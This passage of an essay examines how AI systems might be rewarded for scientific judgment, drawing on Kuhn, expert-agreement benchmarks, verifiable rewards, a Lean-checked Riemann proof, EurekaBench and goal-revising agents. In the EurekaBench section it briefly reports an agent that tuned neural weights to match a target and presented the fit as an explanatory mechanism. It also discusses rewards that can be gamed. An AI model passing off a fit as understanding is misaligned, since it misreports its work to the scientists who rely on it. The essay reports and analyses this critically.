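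Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on the better of two proposals only 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Afterwards the figure was 49 percent, but among judgments that a researcher called strongly confident, agreement rose from 59 to 68 percent. Baig and colleagues kept only confident post-discussion judgments in which the two proposals were at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs.

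Other researchers agree with the labels on these pairs an estimated 77 percent of the time. For many pairs, no other researcher had rated both proposals, so the estimate compares scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both, agreement was 83 percent.

The best of the AI models tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60 percent of the time, and nearly all the others were close to chance. With so few pairs, each score could be off by about ten points. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies a much lower score on the other 18. On those 18, the models tended to prefer whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Two of the models near chance, Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the best on general tests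 of AI agents, so skill at those tests doesn't seem to carry over to judging proposals.

The human labels have weaknesses too. A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about six minutes to assess each proposal alone and four more to discuss it.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used an AI model to sort the reasons for disagreement. In 17 percent of cases one person had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent one person didn't know about earlier work. Discussion can correct these mistakes. In 23 percent the researchers made different predictions, for example about how widely a technique would work, and an experiment might settle these. In another 21 percent they valued importance, tractability and novelty differently, or combined them differently. Kuhn described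 this last kind of disagreement, which neither a more careful reading nor an experiment would remove.

We can work out roughly what disagreement does to a judge's score. Suppose that in every pair a proportion *q* of experts prefers the same proposal. Two experts chosen at random agree with probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)².

If two experts agree 68 percent of the time, *q*, the chance that an expert picks the majority's favourite, is 0.8. A judge that always picked that favourite would match a single expert's label 80 percent of the time, and no judge could do better. If experts agree 53 percent of the time, the limit is about 62 percent. A machine judge can therefore agree with experts more often than they agree with each other just by learning the majority view, without having better judgment than any of them.

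Training on a single label treats an expert's disagreement with the majority as noise, whether she misread the proposal or cares more about novelty than her colleagues do. This is right if she misread it, but if she weighs scientific values differently, training treats the majority's weighting as correct without anyone having argued for it.

Filtering out the contested pairs avoids this and makes sense for a test that needs reliable answers, but it removes the cases that Kuhn's argument is about. A model could score 100 percent on the 92 pairs and still give no defensible answer where confident experts disagree. A personal model keeps the disagreement but doesn't produce the single ranking that a funding body wanted.

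### Recommendations that change the record

All of these systems learn from what scientists have done or said. If scientists start to follow the systems' advice, the systems will be learning partly from their own effects. Khosrowi borrows a term from social science, performativity, for predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a forecast that a bank will run out of money can make it run out by causing customers to withdraw their savings.

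Suppose ten teams could work on either of two equally promising topics, and a judge trained on citations rates one of them higher. Eight teams follow its recommendation. If each team publishes one paper and cites every other paper on its topic, the papers on the recommended topic get seven citations each, and the other two papers get one each. The judge's forecast was correct, and the next judge will learn from these citations that the recommended topic was better.

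So far, developers have mostly tested such systems on past research, which the predictions could not have affected. Khosrowi points out that accuracy means less once scientists use a system, because it might show that the system has found research worth doing or only that people do what it recommends. A recommender would look equally accurate whether it sped up work that would have happened anyway, led scientists to good projects they would have missed, or drew them away from good projects into ones not worth doing. Some scientists might also avoid a recommended topic because they expect too much competition, which would make a good forecast look wrong.

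Khosrowi also objects that developers treat predictions about research as recommendations. Two well-connected institutions may be likely to combine their specialities, but this doesn't make the combination valuable. Some designers have instead built systems that suggest ideas scientists would probably not think of, but an idea's being unlikely is no better a reason to pursue it. Both approaches need an independent standard of what is worth pursuing, which a record of past choices can't supply.

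The published record may already be changing. Bao and colleagues found that all 26 AI models proposed null hypotheses, which say that there is no effect or no difference, less often than scientists did, probably because journals publish few null results and so few appear in the models' training data. The team then examined 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science. The share that reported no null findings had been falling for years, but it rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The timing alone doesn't prove that AI was the cause. If it was, the next models will have even fewer null results in their training data.

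Scientists' standards also change. Bao and colleagues argue that communities keep revising what counts as novel or feasible, and that a model can learn current taste much more easily than it can learn how taste changes. Kuhn thought that values changed slowly, so a model trained this year might be a fair guide for some time. But if enough scientists relied on it, they would have fewer occasions to revise their standards, and the community would lose some of the variety that spreads its risks.

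A funding body could test for some of these effects by giving recommendations to a random half of its applicants and comparing what the two halves produce. Khosrowi thinks evaluators may need this kind of experiment. The funding body would have to judge the results by something other than citations, since a recommendation can raise a project's citations whether or not the project was worth doing.

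## AI systems trained on scores that can be checked

A reward learned from citations or experts' ratings repeats the biases of the people who did the citing or rating. For some tasks designers don't need anyone's opinion, because a computer program can check the answer. An AI system that writes a mathematical proof gets a reward of 1 if a proof checker accepts every step, and 0 otherwise. A system that predicts a measurement gets a higher reward the closer its prediction is to the measured value. AI researchers call these verifiable rewards. Designers can use them to train a system on a huge number of problems without anyone reading its answers.

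The same kind of check can guide a search without further training. *EurekAgent* (2026) describes a family of systems that do this, including FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. In these systems, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the system builds on the versions that score well.

Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, call this the "easy problem" of science. They call it easy only because somebody has already specified what to optimise, and they admit that it can be very difficult. The "hard problem" is working out what to optimise.

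### A computer-checked proof

Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that it gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's model Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

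The groups that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics confirmed the proof the next day. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists what they had to establish: that the formal statement matches the informal one, that the code compiles, that it proves the statement, and that it doesn't rely on a bug in Lean. A computer can do much of this, but people still have to read the formal statement and agree that it correctly states the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge also guided Claude for months, so Claude didn't produce the proof with only a checker to help.

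Alpöge published no readable version. He first said that one would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge's guess that most of it is unnecessary. A proof checker does not penalize unnecessary pages, so it would give the same reward to a one-page proof that any student could follow.

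On the same day, a 940-page draft proof by another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, appeared online, and readers using AI models soon reported problems in it. A checker gives 0 to a proof with a gap and 1 to Alpöge's, and those scores are correct if the question is whether the hypothesis is proved. But someone looking for ideas to use elsewhere might learn more from a readable draft with a gap than from 17 million lines of correct code.

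Designers could subtract a small penalty from the score for every line of a proof. They would then have to choose the size of the penalty, and the shortest proof is often not the clearest.

### Solving problems and understanding them

In September 2026, before this proof appeared, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. In their declaration, which Terence Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they called solving problems "only a tool and proxy for achieving the primary goal of conceptual understanding". Tao, one of the 25, had said at a congress in July that mathematicians need to ask what their goals and values are (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026).

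Their argument is partly historical. When a mathematician solved a famous problem, it was a reliable sign that somebody had found new ideas, which other people then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. Solved problems were a good measure of understanding because people could hardly solve them without gaining it. An AI system can produce a solution without anyone gaining that understanding, and then the number of solved problems is no longer a good measure of it.

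The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed with much of this but refused to sign the letter. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that end, to those who mainly want to understand and see problems as the means. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and he didn't want to tell many of his colleagues that their temperament was wrong. This is very close to Kuhn's view of scientists. If Gowers is right, a reward for solved problems favours one legitimate set of weights over another, and so would a reward for understanding.

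Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two other replies. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians have always used theorems they haven't fully digested. Some proofs, such as that of the classification of finite simple groups, already run to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. In his view, a machine's verified proof therefore adds to the tools mathematicians can use. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most. But he points out that universities have for decades rewarded mathematicians for output by counting their papers and citations, and he finds it strange to then blame machines for producing output efficiently.

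Doğan's point seems right, and it means the misaligned objective is older than the AI systems. Nguyen's comparison is less convincing. Perhaps no one person understands the whole classification, but somebody had to understand each part to write it. A proof that exists only as code may have parts that nobody has ever understood. People can still use the theorem, as Nguyen says, but they can't yet use the ideas behind it.

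### Theories that predict worse at first

Most of science has no proof checker, so the obvious verifiable reward is successful prediction. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, argues that this reward would often come too late or go to the wrong theory. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

Patel's main example is Copernicus. He considers Copernicus's system less accurate than Ptolemy's and no simpler, which is a harsher verdict than Kuhn's. A moving earth implies a yearly shift in the stars' apparent positions, but the shift was too small for anyone to measure until Friedrich Bessel did in 1838. Astronomers had accepted the earth's motion long before that, using judgment that Patel thinks nobody understands well enough to turn into a reward.

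He also compares the cases of Uranus and Mercury. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he said it would be. Mercury's orbit also differed from the Newtonian prediction, by 43 arcseconds a century, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan. Vulcan didn't exist, and in 1915 Einstein's general relativity explained the discrepancy. Astronomers reasoned the same way both times, and nothing available beforehand showed that the reasoning would work for Uranus but not for Mercury.

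One possible answer is to make the reward cover a longer period. Suppose an old theory scores 0.80 for accuracy every decade, while a new one starts at 0.70 and gains 0.05 a decade as people improve it.

| Decade | Old theory | New theory | Old theory's total | New theory's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.60 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.40 | 2.25 |
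| 4 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 3.20 | 3.10 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 4.80 | 4.95 |

The new theory predicts better from the fourth decade, but its total score isn't ahead until the sixth. The result also depends on how much later decades count. If each decade counts 90 percent as much as the one before, the new theory is still ahead after six decades, but at 80 percent the old theory is ahead. The designer has to choose this rate, and the evidence doesn't determine it.

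A long record of predictions made in advance would have resolved most of Patel's cases. After astronomers failed to find Vulcan, a defender of Newton's theory could have blamed a cloud of dust, then a magnetic field that disturbed the instruments. Each excuse implies a new prediction, so the theory would have lost more points each time astronomers looked and found nothing. Patel's objection is therefore weak against using prediction to judge theories in hindsight, but much stronger against using it to train an AI system, which can't learn much from one reward every fifty years.

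Designers could try to speed this up by giving a system only the observations available in 1600 and rewarding it for predicting those of the next century. But if a model's training data includes modern books, it already contains the outcome, and history has few such episodes to train on. It is also unclear which theory should earn the reward, since the sun-centred system that eventually predicted well used Kepler's ellipses instead of Copernicus's circles.

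Patel concludes that a society of AI scientists would need members with idiosyncratic biases who stick to unpromising ideas for decades. Such an idea can turn out to have merit, as William Prout's did. In 1815 he proposed that the atomic weights of all elements are whole numbers. Chlorine came out at 35.5, and better measurements gave 35.46, which looked worse for his hypothesis. Almost a century later chemists realised that chlorine is a mixture of atoms with different weights. Patel's conclusion applies Kuhn's argument about spreading risk to AI scientists. Patel wants to invest in all the rival programmes at once, but no budget covers every idea that might turn out like Prout's, so somebody still has to choose which ones to fund.

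### Good predictions from poor mechanisms

Patel's examples concern theories that predict badly and turn out to be right. A system can also predict well without finding out why things happen. Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents for this in October 2026, in *EurekaBench*. They worked with specialists to set 26 research problems that scientists have only partly solved, in neuroscience, astrophysics, plasma physics, geophysics, chemistry and computer science.

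Each agent starts with some puzzling observations and can run experiments in a simulator, with a limit of four hours per problem. It then submits an explanation of the mechanism, a program that makes predictions from it, and a record of its experiments. The scoring has three parts:

- The mechanism must respect basic facts of the field. If it breaks any of these constraints, the combined score for that problem is zero.
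- The program's predictions are compared with data the agent has not seen.
- Two AI judges answer yes-or-no questions about what the mechanism explains. There are 306 of these across the benchmark. One problem asks about Antarctic ice shelves, for instance, and its questions include why ice deforms differently when squeezed and when stretched.

The table shows the results for four of the agents. The human scores are for the best mechanisms scientists have found so far.

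| | Prediction | Insight questions | Problems with a broken constraint | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 | 29.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 | 27.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 28.8% | 25.2% | 16 of 26 | 12.9% |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 | 63.7% |

The two best agents predicted almost as well as the scientists but explained much less. They tied on prediction, so a reward for prediction alone would have scored them equally, although Fable 5.1 answered far more of the insight questions and GPT-6 Astra broke constraints on fewer problems. Fable 5.1 is slightly ahead on the combined score, which gives one point to each insight question and up to one point to each test of prediction. The weight on insight therefore depends on how many questions the specialists happened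 to write.

Specialists who read some of the agents' records found cases where an agent had presented a fit as an explanation. In a problem about how an animal searches for food, one agent adjusted the connection strengths between neurons until the output matched the target, then offered the result as the mechanism.

The gap between agents and people is probably smaller than it looks in the table. The specialists based many of the questions on what human scientists had already discovered, which favours the human mechanisms, and an agent that found something else of interest got no credit for it. The scientists also had much longer than four hours. But Geng and colleagues suspect that the AI judges were sometimes too generous to the agents. Fable 5.1's score for insight fell from 42.4 to 22.7 percent when the judges could no longer run further experiments of their own.

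In another test, the researchers gave Fable 5.1 the insight questions in advance for two of the problems. Insight's contribution to its combined score rose by 32.5 points on one and 15.8 on the other, whereas general advice to find a mechanism useful for future research added only 10.0 and 7.9. So agents can aim at understanding fairly well once someone has turned it into a list of questions, but a scientist who has just seen something puzzling doesn't have that list.

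### Computable versions of understanding, surprise and interest

In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (2026), the physicist Mario Krenn and the philosopher Heather Champion propose a research programme to write down what such lists leave implicit. It would turn understanding, curiosity, surprise, interest, creativity and novelty into objectives that a computer can calculate and that apply equally to people and machines. They imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every experiment in particle physics. Scientists would be delighted to have it but would still want to know how it arrived at its answers.

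Surprise is the easiest of these to calculate. One measure, Shannon's surprisal, is high whenever an observation is improbable. Another, Bayesian surprise, measures how far the observation changes the observer's beliefs. If *p* is the probability of each theory before the observation and *q* its probability afterwards, Bayesian surprise is the sum over all the theories of

*q* × log₂(*q*/*p*).

Surprisal and Bayesian surprise differ for a broken instrument that produces random readings. Each reading may have a probability of one in a thousand, which gives it a surprisal of about 10 bits. But if the reading is equally improbable under every theory, it changes no beliefs, so its Bayesian surprise is zero. A system that maximised Bayesian surprise would stop seeking readings from the instrument once it had learned that they were random.

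Bayesian surprise depends on what the observer believed beforehand. The two chemists who gave an old theory prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 both saw a result four times as probable on the new theory. The surprise was 0.24 bits for the first chemist and 0.32 bits for the second. Anyone who uses surprise as a reward has to decide whose beliefs to measure it against, and a system could get a higher reward by starting out confidently wrong.

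Understanding is harder to score. The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks say that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it and can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. The last condition makes little sense for a computer, which calculates everything, so Krenn and Champion turned this definition into a test of whether a system can teach what it knows. The test can't yet serve as a reward because it can't be run on a large scale.

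The definition inspired Krenn's algorithm Theseus, which represents quantum experiments as graphs and removes every unnecessary part. Physicists can usually understand its designs at once and apply the ideas to other experiments. But when Krenn and two colleagues used AI to design gravitational-wave detectors, they got more than a dozen designs that should be more sensitive than the human ones. After studying them for half a year, they still couldn't explain why the designs work.

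Krenn's group asked more than a hundred research leaders to rate how interesting AI-generated ideas were. The group now has over four thousand ratings but can't explain what makes an idea interesting. Krenn and Champion also worry about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once people or machines aim at it. Even if they succeed with every item on their list, someone will still have to weigh the six resulting numbers against each other, such as surprise against understanding, just as scientists have to weigh Kuhn's five values.

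### Agents that revise their own goals

Other researchers have accepted that the first objective will be wrong and built systems that change it. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGA, a system with two loops. The inner loop searches for the designs that score best on the current objectives. The outer loop looks for what is wrong with those designs, then writes new objectives or changes the weights on the existing ones.

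In one test, SAGA had to design antibiotics. Its initial objectives were to kill the bacterium *E. coli*, avoid harming people, and avoid copying known drugs. A version that kept these objectives fixed produced molecules with high predicted activity that made poor drugs. The full system detected that more active molecules tended to be less suitable as drugs, and that many of its best molecules contained parts the body would quickly break down. It added an objective for stability in the body, and the next molecules were better.

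The team made 28 of the molecules. Four of them reduced bacterial growth by more than 80 percent when combined with a substance that weakens the bacteria's outer membrane, and one of the four also did little harm to human cells. In a second test, three of 24 designed nanobodies (small proteins related to antibodies) attached to their target. These early results come from laboratory tests rather than from the scores that SAGA wrote for itself.

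SAGA has three settings, which differ in who judges a revision. Scientists can help the system analyse results and choose new objectives, comment only on the results, or leave everything to the AI agents. Even in the last case, people supplied the starting goals and the measures that Du and colleagues used to decide whether the revised objectives had helped. Some such measure is needed because a revision can only be an improvement by a standard that it doesn't change.

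Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) write in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* that an objective for choosing objectives "simply pushes the same specification and gaming problem up one level". Their system searches for programs that solve a type of logic puzzle faster, and scores the candidates by a weighted vote among 42 objectives written by AI. It converts each objective's ranking of the candidates into points and gives more weight to objectives that agree with the others. On the largest puzzles, the best program needed less than a thirty-eighth as many steps as a tuned standard method.

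This vote can let a third program affect the order of two others, like the points systems that broke Arrow's independence condition. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that if most of the objectives share a mistake, they gain weight because they agree with one another. A supervising AI agent can reduce the weight of objectives it rates as unreliable, but the result then also depends on that agent's assessment.

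The researchers compared the vote with a single formula supplied by an expert. They judged both by the largest puzzles a program could usually solve within a set budget. The search reached puzzles of 2,560 variables in one run with the expert's formula and 640 in another. The full voting system reached 1,280, and it reached 905 without the supervising agent. With so few runs, it is hard to say which approach is better. The researchers chose the measure themselves, and none of the agents could revise it.

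Both teams could tell whether a revision had worked because nobody disputes that a drug should survive in the body or that a faster program is better. Scientific revolutions are harder to judge. Battleday and Gershman point out that before Lavoisier, chemists weighed solids and liquids but didn't routinely measure the air around them, so the weights before and after a reaction seldom matched. Lavoisier set the goal that they should match once air was included. Years later, the computer program STAHLp rediscovered oxygen from two statements, but its designers had picked the statements and the goal in hindsight. If an agent in 1780 had proposed Lavoisier's goal, its judges would have disagreed about the revision for the same reasons chemists disagreed about oxygen and phlogiston.

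### Where one score is safest

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. He is writing about research on making AI systems safe, but the distinction applies more widely. In what he calls "number-go-up" work, the main question is whether some clear quantity has improved. In normal science, a term he uses more loosely than Kuhn and extends to mathematics, people can test claims by experiment or check them by proof. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, neither method helps much, and people have to rely on thinking about the claims. He believes humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement in conceptual research.

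A single score is safest for work that aims to improve a number, provided that the number is what people want, such as a program's running time. A molecule's predicted activity doesn't meet this condition, as SAGA's fixed-goal version showed, because the search finds molecules whose high scores come from errors in the prediction. Laboratory measurements are less vulnerable to this problem.

In normal science, we can safely use a score to settle narrow questions, such as whether a theorem is true or whether a hypothesis fits new data. But normal science in Carlsmith's sense also includes judging how interesting a result is, which no automatic check can measure. The agents in *EurekaBench* were doing normal science in this sense, yet their prediction scores were a poor guide to how much they had explained. Conceptual research has nothing to check an answer against, so a reward has to come from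 somebody's judgment, which brings all the problems of learning from experts.

A question can also stop being conceptual when new tools appear, because Carlsmith defines conceptual research by the tools available for evaluating it. In 1600 no observation or proof could decide between Brahe and Copernicus, but by 1838 an astronomer with a good enough telescope could decide between them by observation.
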